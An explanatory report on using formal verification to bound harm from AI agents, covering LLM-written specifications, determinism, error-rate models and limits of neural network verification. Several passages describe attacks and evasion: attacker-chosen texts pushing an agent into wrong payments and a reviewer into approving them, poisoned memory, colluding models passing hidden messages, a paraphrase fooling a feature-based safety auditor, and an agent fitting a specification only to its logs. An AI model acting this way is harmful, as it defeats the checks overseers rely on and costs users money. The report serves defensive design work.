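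Fang and Xiong (2026), in *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, had an AI agent do all of this for an interpreter, a program that executes another machine's instructions, in this case 47 basic ones from the RISC-V processor design. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7, worked from the text of the official manual, and finished within 30 minutes. It wrote 1,859 lines of Rocq, of which 937 define types and functions and 922 contain specifications and proofs. An extraction tool produced 2,848 lines of C++ from the definitions.

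The JALR instruction jumps to an address computed from a register and an offset, and stores a return address in a second register. One of the theorems states that the jump address is even for every machine state, choice of registers and offset. A function that always jumped to address 0 would satisfy this too, so the agent also specified that the address must match the manual's formula, and that memory and every register except the one for the return address must stay the same.

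These guarantees hold for the C++ program only if the extraction tool preserves the meaning of the definitions, which Fang and Xiong assume. One risk is that the tool turns Rocq's integers, which have no upper limit, into 64-bit integers in C++. This is safe for the interpreter's machine words, which stay below 2³², but a program that computed with numbers too large for 64 bits could give different results in Rocq and in C++.

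The agent also wrote 88 lines of unverified C++ for input, output and other tasks that the Rocq functions can't perform. The complete program passed 265 tests and ran on 98.2 million automatically varied inputs without crashing or hanging. This is useful evidence about the 88 lines, but the automatic inputs could reveal only crashes and hangs, not wrong answers. Language models wrote both the specifications and the 265 tests, and no person reviewed the specifications, so the same misreading of the manual could appear in both.

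The interpreter suits extraction well, because nearly all of it is calculation. In an agent system, most of the code communicates with databases, tools and language models. For the budget, an engineer could extract the rule that decides whether a payment may proceed:

```
Definition decide (memory cost : nat) : option nat :=
  if cost <=? memory then Some (memory - cost) else None.
```

The function `decide` returns the new amount, or `None` for a refusal. When it returns an amount, it is easy to prove that this amount plus the cost equals the old amount. But ordinary code has to read the memory, call `decide` and write the result. If that code doesn't hold a lock throughout, another agent can commit between the read and the write, and the lost update can happen again even though `decide` is correct.

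### Specifications written by language models

Trace validation and refinement both require a specification of the particular program, and language models now write many of these. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well they do it. It covers eleven systems, from a simple lock with 213 lines of Rust to ZooKeeper's leader election with 5,360 lines of Java. For each one, an AI system receives the source code and writes a TLA+ specification. The benchmark then checks whether the syntax is valid, whether TLC can run the specification, whether it conforms to logs from the real system, and whether it satisfies invariants that experts prepared.

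The first results were poor for complex systems. The best of four language models, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 7.69% on conformance for etcd's version of Raft. When an agent translated the code statement by statement, the score rose to 15.38%. The agent's specification satisfied 92.31% of the invariants, so a specification can pass most invariant checks while matching little of the code.

In May 2026 the benchmark's team published newer results through SIGOPS, a professional association for research on operating systems. The leading language models scored close to 100% on syntax, but averaged about 46% on conformance and 41% on invariants. For these tests, the team split each log into short windows, each containing the state before an action, the action, and the state after it. TLC checks each window separately, so one mismatch does not hide the rest, and each action that occurs in the logs gets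 its own pass rate. One lock operation got no rate because no recorded run had used it.

The team began the project after asking Claude to specify etcd's version of Raft. The result passed the syntax check and ran in TLC, but it was essentially the specification from the appendix of the original Raft paper and reflected very little of how etcd divides its work into steps. Language models are trained on many published TLA+ examples, so they can reproduce a well-known protocol without analysing the code.

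Claude Sonnet's specification of ZooKeeper's leader election shows two ways in which this goes wrong:

- In the real code, each server keeps only the latest vote from every other server, so a new vote replaces the old one. The specification collected votes in a set and kept the old ones. It could therefore reach states that the software never enters, and TLC could report faults that do not exist.
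- When a server receives a message from a later election round, the real code first moves the server to that round and then processes the message. The specification refused such messages. It left out states that the software passes through in every election, so TLC could miss real faults there.

The 46% average is for language models working without a specialised system around them. By the May report, Specula, the same team's agent for writing TLA+ specifications, had scored full marks for both conformance and invariants on the benchmark's tasks. It has an advantage because it checks its specifications against the software's logs, which is also how the benchmark measures conformance, and revises them until they pass. The result is therefore better evidence of how much this feedback helps than of how well a language model understands code on its own.

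Bugs found in other software are better evidence. In *Specula*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) ran the agent on 48 open-source systems, including etcd and the database MongoDB. Specula infers invariants from the code, its documentation and users' bug reports. It writes a specification, validates it against logs, and uses TLC to look for violations of the invariants. It then replays each violation on the real code and turns it into a test that developers can run. Specula found 249 bugs and reproduced all of them. The researchers reported 89 to the developers, who confirmed 68 and fixed 24.

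An agent that must make a specification match a set of logs may adjust it to fit only those logs. Specula guards against this with the same two checks. The specification must accept the logs, and TLC must find no unsafe states in it unless the software has a real bug. This protection depends on the invariants, which the agent also writes and must support with evidence, because the standard invariant is not always the right one. In Raft, for example, an entry counts as committed only once a majority of servers have saved it to disk. MongoDB can be configured to commit an entry when a majority hold it in memory, and Specula found in the code's history that this was deliberate. An agent that wrongly inferred such an exception would weaken the invariant and hide a bug.

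### Sixteen fixes to the Claude Agent SDK

Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, did a similar exercise on the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building and running agents. He reported that a couple of short prompts to Claude Opus 5.5 led to 16 code changes that fixed bugs and race conditions.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss this report in *The proof is in the spec*, written for Runtime Verification, a formal verification company. They accept that the bugs are real and call the method excellent for finding more, but they argue that a run like Cherny's only finds bugs and does not prove that the code is correct.

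Finding bugs requires a less accurate formal model than proving correctness does. An engineer can confirm a reported bug by looking at the code, so even an inaccurate model is useful if it draws attention to a real race. A proof of correctness applies to the code only if the model includes everything the code can do. Tolmach and Klaus point out that a language model might leave an error path out of the formal model, or assume that a function never calls back into the code that called it. The proof would still pass even though the fault remained in the code.

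The 16 fixes are therefore good evidence that formalisation finds concurrency faults in agent software with little human effort, but they don't show how many faults remain. One could estimate that number by planting known faults in the toolkit and counting how many the same prompts find. Showing that a particular kind of fault is absent would require a formal model with an established connection to the code.

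For proofs about code, Tolmach and Klaus prefer a translator that follows fixed rules based on the meaning of the programming language. Engineers can prove such a translator correct, and if they find an error in a rule, they can correct every translation that used it. A language model's translation has no such guarantee, and correcting one translation does not improve later ones.

Differential fuzzing takes less work. It runs the program and an executable version of the formal model on the same generated inputs and compares the results. It can catch translation errors but does not prove that the two are equivalent, and it works best on code that gives one answer for each input. When the result depends on timing, the program and the model may both be right and still disagree, so trace validation, which checks whether the specification allows what the program did, is better suited to race conditions.

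The same technique can test the verification tools. *Who checks the model checkers?* (Konnov, 2026) describes FuzzTLA, which generates TLA+ specifications, runs both TLC and Apalache on them, and checks whether their verdicts differ. Konnov and others were still finding serious bugs in both model checkers in early 2026, and programmers have since used AI to write several alternatives to TLC. A bug in a model checker could make it miss a violation, so the trusted base includes the checker as well as the formal model.

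## What the proofs assume about the language model's output

The budget proof and the xv6 kernel's theorem about unverified programs make no assumption about how a language model behaves. An engineer can use a theorem of this kind to argue that a particular harm is impossible:

1. The theorem holds for every output the language model could produce.
2. Every effect the agents have on the outside world passes through the verified layer.
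3. The harm can be stated in that layer's variables, and the theorem rules it out.

Therefore the harm cannot occur, whatever the language model does.

The argument is valid, so its conclusion can be false only if a premise is false. For the shared budget, the harm is spending more than 100 dollars, the verified layer is the code that commits payments, and the variable is `spent`.

### Does the theorem cover every output?

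The budget proof covers every cost between 0 and the amount an agent last read, but it leaves out the code that extracts the cost from the language model's text. An engineer can repair this by including that code in the formal model. Let `Parse` be the function that turns a text into a cost, returning 0 for any text it cannot read as an amount in the range. The missing statement is then

```
\A text : Parse(text, seen[a]) \in 0..seen[a]
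```

This is a claim about a short piece of ordinary software. A proof of it would cover every text, and the module already allows for a reply that never ends.

The induction lets every agent make any choice at every step. The limit therefore holds even when a language model plans many steps ahead, or when two models collude through hidden messages that nobody detects.

Like any safety theorem, this one can't show that the agents do anything useful, since it also holds for a language model that always picks 0.

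### Does every effect pass through the verified layer?

A short request can have many effects. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, an architecture proposal by Sharma and Shah (2026), gives the example of asking an agent to investigate a failed deployment. The agent may read files, start processes, open network connections, use credentials and change configurations. A single command can also do more than its arguments suggest. Lyu and colleagues point out that applying a new configuration to a Kubernetes cluster causes the cluster's control loops to make further changes.

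Reads are even harder to track. Lyu and colleagues cite a measurement on the S-Bus system, which uses agents' network traffic to reconstruct what they have read. On a coding workload, 74% of reads did not appear in that traffic. The missing reads don't matter for a spending limit, but they undermine any proof that depends on knowing everything an agent has read.

Nobody needs to predict what a command will do if the code that carries out an action also enforces the rules for it. If only the payment code has the bank's credentials, an agent with a command line still cannot pay, and engineers can check who has the credentials without knowing anything about the language model. A filter on the agent's final answer runs too late to prevent an action, because the agent has already used its tools.

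Credentials do not prevent the agent from causing a loss through the people who read its text. An agent might write that a supplier has changed its account number, and the user might then send 500 dollars from a personal bank account. That payment never passes through the verified layer, so the theorem about the budget is still true but does not cover the loss.

### A permitted payment that is a mistake

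Suppose a user asks an agent to pay what the household owes, and the agent finds a plumber's invoice for 40 dollars. The plumber is on the list of approved payees, the amount matches the invoice, and the budget holds 100 dollars. The agent's data is current and the payment is in the right format. Every check passes and the agent pays, but the plumber never did the work, so the user loses 40 dollars.

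A different invariant over the same variables would not help. The verified layer could store exactly the same data for a second household, even though the plumber did the work there. Any condition on that data is true in both households or false in both, so a check that blocks the mistaken payment also blocks the correct one.

An engineer can respond by adding variables. If the layer records whether the user has confirmed the repair, the two households differ in the stored data, and the engineer can prove that no payment comes before a confirmation. This approach completely prevents some mistakes, such as paying the same invoice twice, for which the layer only has to store invoice numbers. But a recorded confirmation can be false. If a language model fills in that field after reading the user's emails, the system still depends on the model's judgement, though at an earlier step.

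The engineer can also choose a harm that the existing variables express, such as lost money. Even if every payment is a mistake, the agents lose at most 100 dollars. It is equally easy to state and prove a rule that holds each payment for a day so that the user can cancel it. This seems to me the most practical use of the three-premise argument, because it gives a firm limit on the damage from bad decisions without any claim that the decisions are good.

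### Four kinds of assumption

Other theorems about agents do depend on the language model, to different degrees.

| Assumption about the language model | A claim that needs it | If the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agents never spend more than the limit | – |
| The same input always gives the same output | A stale read that Khan's detector reports made a difference to the agent's output | The stale read still happened, but the agent might have written the same thing anyway |
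| It judges correctly | A run under CoAgent matches some serial order | The final state may match no serial order |
| It errs with a known probability | PerMIT's limit of about 0.9% on the chance that a poisoned memory spreads to all users | The true chance may be higher |

Researchers often choose the first kind on purpose. Khan describes AgentVerify, a separate project that model-checks the orchestration layer and treats the language model as an oracle that may give any answer.

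### Determinism

Khan treats each call to a language model as deterministic, so what an agent writes depends only on the values it read and the tools it could see. His proofs do not use this assumption, so they still hold when the model gives different answers to the same input.

The assumption matters only for inferring that an agent that read an outdated value would have acted differently with a current one. Khan measured how often this inference is correct, and the rate ranged from 0% for the editor to 100% for the reviewer. In all of those cases, the agent had read a cell before anyone wrote to it. He also ran a controlled task in which one written value replaced another and the agent had to assign one of three priorities. The decision changed in 150 of 200 cases (75%).

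Rerunning a prompt can change the answer by chance, which would inflate such figures. Chance probably contributed little, because in the controlled task the decision changed almost every time the two values called for different priorities and stayed the same when they did not. Khan suggests that a runtime could use the rate for each role to decide which stale reads justify redoing work. He keeps this part outside the verified code because it relies on measurements.

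Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a setting called the *temperature* controls how random each choice is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, but this alone may not make the assumption true.

For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one language model 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

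The cause was the way servers group requests. To use its hardware efficiently, a server runs many users' requests through the language model together in a batch. The size of the batch affects how the processor splits up long sums. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result:

```
(0.1 + 10^20) - 10^20  =  0
0.1 + (10^20 - 10^20)  =  0.1
```

The differences are usually far smaller than in this example. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one is ranked first, and every later token depends on that choice. The server would give the same results for an identical batch, but a user can't control who else is sending requests.

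Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depends on the batch, and all 1,000 replies were identical. In a test with a smaller language model, this change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. *LLM-42* (2026) found that if one request in a batch needs deterministic output, the whole batch has to use the slower routines, and its throughput falls by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) gets determinism mostly by scheduling and padding the batches, because many fast routines give a token the same result anywhere in a batch of fixed shape. A fixed random seed does not help because, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, it controls the random choice of tokens but not the rounding.

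Output can also vary without batching, because servers often save their intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another request starts the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested the effect of this reuse on 80 multi-step tasks, sending one request at a time to rule out batching. With reuse switched off, repeated runs matched in every token. Switching it on changed one small language model's output in 37.4% of tasks, and in 82.5% when the model's weights were compressed to four bits. The saved results depend on earlier requests, so the request alone does not determine the reply.

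For an agent, one changed token can lead to a different tool call and then to a different result. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that temperature zero only delays the point at which runs diverge. For one coding agent, it moved the median position of the first difference between two runs from token 5 to token 56. A stable average can also hide a good deal of change in individual tasks. *ReFold* (2026) ran seven agent configurations twice at temperature zero on 50 tasks each. In six of the seven pairs, the number of solved tasks changed by at most 3, but 2 to 7 tasks flipped in each direction.

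Hidden server state also affects proofs that compare two runs. PerMIT's Reasoning Integrity assumes that the protected language model's choices depend only on what it has received and on random numbers. If the quarantined language model runs on the same server, a long hostile text could change the batch and very slightly alter the protected model's calculations. An attacker could hardly control this effect, and running the models on separate servers would prevent it.

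Even perfect determinism would have limited value. According to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026), it is lost when the processor or software version changes, so engineers can replay a run exactly only on the same setup. An agent's prompt also includes what it read from shared memory, which depends on the order in which the agents' steps interleave. Determinism mainly helps engineers reproduce failures. It does not make the output correct, and a deterministic agent that makes a wrong payment will make it again whenever it receives the same prompt.

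### Correct judgement

CoAgent, which notifies an agent when its information has changed, needs a much stronger assumption. The proof by Lyu and colleagues that its runs match a serial order requires three things of each agent:

- Working alone from a suitable starting state, it would complete its task.
- It acts on shared state only through registered tools, stays within the reads and writes that each tool declares, and takes in every notification before its next action.
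- When notified, it correctly decides which parts of its work the change affects and redoes exactly those.

Software enforces most of the second requirement, but this requirement, too, depends partly on a language model's judgement. When an agent needs a tool that doesn't exist yet, CoAgent has another language-model agent build it and declare what it reads and writes. If the declaration omits an item, changes to that item trigger no notification.

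The third depends on it completely. If agent B had ignored the notification about `geo`, the system would still have applied all writes in the right order, but the canary would have kept the bad image. The agents got this wrong in 5 of the 100 trials, though Lyu and colleagues expect stronger language models to do better.

An error rate of 5% adds up quickly. If an agent makes 20 judgements, each independently wrong with probability 0.05, the chance of at least one error is

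```
1 - 0.95^20  =  0.64
```

In 64% of such sessions, the theorem's condition would fail, so the theorem would guarantee nothing about the result. The 5% error rate is uncertain. A 95% confidence interval for 5 errors in 100 independent trials runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%, which gives a 28% to 91% chance of at least one error in 20 judgements. The 5% is also a rate per trial, so it overstates the rate per judgement if some trials contained several notifications.

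Independence is doubtful too. The trials were ten repetitions of ten tasks, and most of the errors may have come from one or two of the tasks. If errors cluster in certain kinds of task, many sessions will have none and a few will have several. An early error can also cause later ones, because an agent that wrongly dismisses a notification goes on reasoning from the outdated value. Without independence, if each judgement has a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one error in 20 judgements could be anywhere from 5%, if the errors always occur together, to 100%, if they never do.

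CoAgent requires payments and emails to wait for all earlier agents. This prevents a payment based on a value that an earlier agent might still change, but not one based on a notification that the agent has already misjudged. For payments and emails, checking the relevant facts at the moment of commitment, as Zheng and colleagues tested, is safer because it does not rely on the agent's judgement.

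### Known probabilities of error

If engineers know how often a language model errs, they can calculate how likely a harm is instead of trying to rule it out. Probabilistic model checking, which *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026) introduces, extends ordinary model checking to systems with random behaviour. A common formal model for this is a Markov chain, in which the probability of each next step depends only on the current state.

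Suppose an agent proposes the wrong payment 2% of the time. A reviewer approves 10% of the wrong payments and 95% of the right ones, and after a rejection the agent starts again. These rates are invented for illustration. Let *x* be the probability that the process ends in a wrong payment. Either the reviewer approves a wrong proposal at once, or a rejection returns the process to the start:

```
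x  =  0.02 * 0.10  +  (0.02 * 0.90 + 0.98 * 0.05) * x
x  =  0.002 / 0.933  =  0.0021
```

The chance is about 0.21% per payment, but about 19% that at least one of 100 payments is wrong.

Model checkers such as Storm and PRISM do this calculation for much larger chains. Engineers write the requirement in a logic called PCTL, for example as `P<0.01 [ F wrong_payment ]`, where `F` means "eventually". The formula is true if the probability of ever reaching a wrong payment is below 1%, so one payment satisfies it and a series of 100 does not. As *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) explains, Storm computes the probability from the whole chain, up to a small numerical error, whereas a simulation estimates it from sampled runs. The difference matters for rare events, because a simulation of 1,000 payments would contain only about two wrong ones,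 too few for a good estimate.

Researchers have begun to apply these tools to language models. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) treats text generation as a Markov chain. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) checks a language model that chooses a sequence of actions. The memoryless assumption is an important restriction, because most agents base their decisions on a whole conversation. A chain with a state for every possible conversation would be enormous.

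The tool COOL-MC builds the chain by querying the decision-maker for an action in every reachable state and following only that action. If the decision-maker is a language model that might return a different action the next time it is queried in the same state, Storm's result applies to the recorded actions and not necessarily to the running agent.

Little work of this kind has been done yet for complete agents. Dantas and colleagues found only one study on probabilistic safety in their survey. They suggest learning a Markov chain from an agent's recorded runs and checking, for instance, that the probability of accessing data without authentication is below 0.01.

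Learning the rates takes many runs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives

```
Pr( |measured rate - true rate| >= e )  <=  2 * exp(-2 * k * e^2)
```

for *k* independent runs. To be 95% sure of a rate to within 10 percentage points, an engineer needs 185 runs. To be as sure to within 1 point, the number is about 18,400. Khan considered using such a bound to estimate how often a stale value changes an agent's output, but left it unproved because Verus has no theory of real-number probability.

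Rocq does have the mathematics needed to reason about probability. *Error Credits* (2024) presents Eris, a separation logic that treats the permitted probability of error as a resource, like ownership of a memory location. A proof that starts with *ε* credits shows that the program breaks its specification with probability at most *ε*. Before a random draw, the proof may assign a different number of credits to each outcome, as long as the average does not exceed the number available. An outcome that receives one credit needs no further argument, since every probability is at most 1.

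CoAgent's 20 judgements show how this works. Let *ε*ₙ be the credits needed when *n* judgements remain, with *ε*₀ = 0. The proof gives a full credit to the outcome "error" and keeps enough for the remaining judgements otherwise:

```
ε_n   =  0.05 * 1  +  0.95 * ε_(n-1)
ε_20  =  1 - 0.95^20  =  0.64
```

A cruder proof that set aside 0.05 credits for each judgement would need a full credit and would establish nothing. The 64% bound still relies on independence, because the program being verified makes a fresh draw each time. For systems with several agents, the logic also has to handle concurrency. *Contextual Refinement of Higher-Order Concurrent Probabilistic Programs (Extended Version)* (2025) is one of several recent works on concurrent probabilistic programs.

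### When the rates change

*Elton* (Li, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) extends Eris to programs that run unknown, possibly hostile code. All its proofs are checked in Rocq. In one example, a program flips a coin and stores the result where the hostile code can't read it. That code may order a new flip or turn the coin over any number of times. The coin still ends up heads with probability one half, provided the hostile code finishes. If the code could read the coin, it could force heads every time by turning the coin over only when it showed tails.

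A measured error rate has the same weakness, because it describes how a language model performs on inputs that nobody chose for their effect on it. An attacker who can try many texts on the same model learns which ones work and sends only those, as Das and colleagues did with their attack emails. In the payment example, suppose an attacker's text makes the agent propose a wrong payment half the time and makes the reviewer approve 80% of wrong payments. The chance of a wrong payment then rises from 0.21% to 46%. Storm would calculate both figures correctly, but each is accurate only if the rates the engineer supplies are accurate.

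An engineer who doesn't trust the rates can use a Markov decision process, a formal model that leaves some choices open, and compute the highest probability of harm over all those choices. If the attacker controls both the proposal and the review, that probability is 1. The engineer then has to rely on a guarantee that doesn't depend on the language model, such as the spending limit.

Rates can also change without an attacker, for example when a provider updates its language model. In Khan's test of withdrawn plans, which used the same task with three families of language model, the supervising agent withdrew its plan in 0%, 15.5% and 44.5% of sessions. A probability estimate based on the first family would have been useless for the third. Khan's guarantee against causal cascades held for all three, because its proof does not depend on how often withdrawals happen.

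## Proving properties of the neural network itself

If engineers could prove how a language model behaves, they would not need to assume an error rate. This is possible in principle. A neural network's weights stay fixed after training, so it computes a definite function made of multiplications, additions and a few simple operations. In the notation of this report, the standard claim that Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) describe in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* is

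```
\A x \in X : Good(f(x))
```

Here `f` is the network, `X` is a region of inputs, and `Good` describes the acceptable outputs. A verifier searches `X` for an input whose output is unacceptable. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the claim.

Researchers most often study *local robustness*. For a photograph that the network labels correctly, `X` contains every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most a small amount ε, and `Good` requires the same label. Other claims concern physical quantities. For example, the ACAS Xu networks take the state of the aircraft as input and advise how to turn to avoid a collision.

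### Bounding a small network by hand

The function `ReLU(z)` returns `z` if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Consider a network with one input, two hidden units and one output:

```
h1 = ReLU(x)
h2 = ReLU(-x)
y  = h1 + h2
```

This network computes the absolute value of `x`, so if `x` lies between −1 and 1, `y` lies between 0 and 1. *Interval bound propagation* tries to establish this by computing the lowest and highest possible value at each step:

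```
x  in [-1, 1]
h1 in [0, 1]
h2 in [0, 1]
y  in [0, 2]
```

The result is sound, because it includes every output the network can produce, but it is twice as wide as it should be. `h1` and `h2` cannot both be 1, because `h1` reaches 1 only when `x` is 1 and `h2` only when `x` is −1. The intervals do not record this connection, so the method allows both values at once and cannot prove, for example, that `y` is at most 1.5, although this is true.

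A tighter method, CROWN, keeps each bound as a linear function of the input. Between −1 and 1, the graph of `ReLU(x)` never rises above the straight line that joins its endpoints, and the same holds for `ReLU(-x)`:

```
ReLU(x)   <=  (x + 1) / 2
ReLU(-x)  <=  (1 - x) / 2
y         <=  (x + 1) / 2 + (1 - x) / 2  =  1
```

The two `x` terms cancel, which gives the correct upper limit. The lower limit is 0 because ReLU is never negative.

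CROWN is not always exact. At `x = 0`, the two lines add up to 1, but the true output is 0. Later layers can magnify such errors. A refinement called α-CROWN reduces them by adjusting the slopes of the lower bounds but cannot always eliminate them.

Splitting the problem into cases also recovers the lost precision. If `x` is at least 0, then `h2` is 0 and `h1` lies between 0 and 1. If `x` is negative, then `h1` is 0 and `h2` lies between 0 and 1. Plain intervals now give the exact answer in both cases. Verifiers automate this with *branch and bound*, which splits a region, computes new bounds for each part, and splits again wherever the answer is still unclear.

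Each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative may double the number of cases to check, so 50 such units can produce 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, cases. The verification problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and branch and bound takes exponential time in the worst case.

Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 units. Its main weight matrix took about 4 gigabytes, but computing CROWN bounds for a batch of 2,048 inputs took almost 27. Splitting the calculation between two processors halved the memory each one needed. However, in deeper networks this method had to use plain intervals for some intermediate bounds. The results matched those from a single processor almost exactly with two layers, but differed by up to 5.6 with four layers and up to 792 with six. The bounds were still sound, but far too wide to be useful.

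### Why language models are harder

Language models use *attention*, which determines how much each token draws on the others. The network scores each pair of tokens by multiplying two lists of numbers, then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Both lists depend on the input, so a method that bounds them separately loses the connection between them, as with `h1` and `h2`.

Ignoring that the weights add up to 1 also loses information. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example with three weights:

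| Weight | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The weights must sum to 1, and their lower bounds of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 already do, so the weights must equal those bounds and the first must be the largest. Taken separately, the bounds don't prove this, because they allow the first and second weights to be equal.

Long inputs further reduce what a verifier can prove. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) examines recurrent networks, which read a text one position at a time and carry a summary forward. It measures the largest change that a verifier can prove harmless. With a method tighter than intervals, increasing the distance from 1 position to 1,024 shrank this limit to less than 0.004% of its original size in one type of network, and to between 1% and 12% in another.

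Text is also discrete, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ texts of 20 tokens, too many to check one by one. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an *embedding*, so verifiers instead bound the network's output over a continuous region around the embedding.

Such a region may contain no other text. In the main experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the region extended only 3% to 7% of the way to the nearest different token. Each certificate therefore covered infinitely many lists of numbers, only one of which corresponded to a sentence that a user could type.

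*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) defines a larger region that spans the embeddings of each word's synonyms. The region covers every combination of those synonyms, but it also includes mixtures that correspond to no word, so a claim can fail because of an input that could never occur. It leaves out paraphrases that change the word order.

Even a proof about real sentences would usually cover only one step of generation. A 500-token reply takes 500 runs of the network, and each chosen token changes the input to the next run, so a proof about the whole reply would have to account for every possible sequence of tokens.

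### The largest networks verified so far

The annual VNN-COMP competition compares verifiers on common hardware. The 2025 edition, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) summarise in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, had 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the next edition had 13 tools and 30 sets. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines the linear bounds described above with branch and bound. These are some of its results:

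| Networks | Parameters | Claim | Proved | Refuted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The turn advice meets safety conditions | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Medium-sized image classifier | 3.6 million | Small pixel changes leave the label unchanged | 139 | 38 | 200 |
| VGGNet16, a large image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values leave the label unchanged | 18 | 0 | 18 |
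| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Small pixel changes leave the label unchanged | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | All points in a box around a sentence's variants get the same label | 418 | 662 | 1,080 |

Of these, the vision transformers are closest to a language model, because they use attention. They have two or three layers, are about 1,800 times smaller than VGGNet16, and label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The designers had removed both the easiest images and those for which they found a counterexample, so the 123 proofs do not indicate a typical success rate.

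Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This result should be treated with caution, because so few of these problems have known counterexamples that a wrong answer of "proved" would rarely be caught. Elsewhere in the competition, ACT gave ten answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one such answer, so the verifier is part of the trusted base. The organisers eventually want each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check, as Rocq's kernel checks Rocq proofs.

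The sentence classifiers are the only text benchmark in the table. One dataset contains questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, and the other contains medical queries. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network then assigns that list to one of two classes. The proofs cover only the small network. A counterexample may also be a list of numbers that no sentence would produce.

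Zhang and colleagues studied claims about attention in the language model GPT-2, in versions with 124 million and 355 million parameters. One such claim is that a part of the network always gives the most weight to a particular token. They examined two attention heads, units that each compute their own attention weights, which earlier researchers had found to track repeated names. On 60 test sentences, with the smallest changes tested, they could prove that the preferred token stayed the same in every case for one head but in only one case for the other. Looking at single inputs would not have revealed this difference.

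These first-layer results are proofs, but results that span several layers depend on an error estimate from sampled inputs, multiplied by a safety factor. The researchers found no counterexample in 450 checks, but a sample can miss the worst case. For the larger version of GPT-2, they certified 41.1% of cases, taking about 45 minutes per sample, although a search for counterexamples found none in 90.9% of cases.

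To understand a language model, researchers often train a second network to imitate part of it using *features*, units whose activity has a recognisable meaning. Ladner and Althoff verified that such an imitation stays within a distance δ of the original for every input in a region. Special training reduced the δ they could prove for one layer of GPT-2 by about 90%. But verifiers could not propagate a region of inputs through the whole language model, so Ladner and Althoff built a separate region at each layer.

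GPT-2, released in 2019, is tiny compared with the language models that run today's agents. Verifying an agent's language model would require a method that handles far larger networks, much longer inputs and whole replies.

### Compact proofs

Understanding how a network works can make a proof about it shorter. Gross and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using very small transformers with one attention layer and no other processing layers. Each network received a list of *K* numbers and had to return the largest. The researchers proved lower bounds on each network's accuracy, which is the share of all possible lists it answers correctly.

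The simplest way to prove a property of the network is to run it on every list. With 64 possible numbers, there are about 17 million lists of four and about 10¹⁸ lists of ten. If the attention layer gives most weight to the largest number and copies it to the output, a proof can instead compare how strongly each number attracts attention with how strongly each smaller one does, then bound the effect of the attention that smaller numbers still receive. There are only 4,096 pairs of numbers, however long the list is.

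Gross and colleagues wrote proofs that relied on different amounts of understanding of how the network works, and found preliminary evidence that more understanding allows shorter proofs. The method can also test an explanation of the network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a verifier program that takes the network's weights and a proposed explanation, and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. An explanation that matches the network well leads to a higher minimum or a shorter calculation.

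The main obstacle was noise, the small deviations between a trained network and the algorithm it approximately follows, which have no pattern that a proof could use. A worst-case proof has to assume that these deviations all favour a wrong answer, so the guarantee weakens as they accumulate. Gross and colleagues suggested estimating typical behaviour instead, which might scale better but would no longer exclude rare failures.

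Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) developed the method further. With the same aim, *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) turns explanations of parts of a transformer into claims that an automatic solver can check. Those claims cover a finite set of inputs for a particular task, not everything a user might type.

### No formula for "honest"

Larger computers and better algorithms may solve the problem of scale, but a verifier also needs the formula `Good`. For an altered photograph, `Good` can require the label that a person has already checked for the original. For text, no accepted formula identifies which possible replies are honest or harmless.

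The same words can be true in one case and false in another, so a formula over the text alone cannot always distinguish accurate replies from inaccurate ones. Honesty also depends on what the speaker believes. Harm depends on the reader and the situation, since instructions for handling a poison could help a pest controller or a murderer.

A formula could instead refer to the language model's internal features. Ladner and Althoff show why this is risky at present. In their example, a safety auditor reads a request about cultivating a pathogen, and the strongest features correctly relate to pathogens. After a small paraphrase, the strongest ones relate to workplace culture, and the auditor would let the request through. With the specially trained imitation of GPT-2, they could prove that only two or three of the 20 strongest features stayed active across the region of similar inputs.

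Another option is to use a second neural network to classify replies as harmful or harmless. A proof would then show that the language model never writes a reply the second network classifies as harmful, but not that those classifications are correct. Probabilistic methods also need a definition of "unsafe". *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), for example, aims to bound the chance of rare unsafe outputs.

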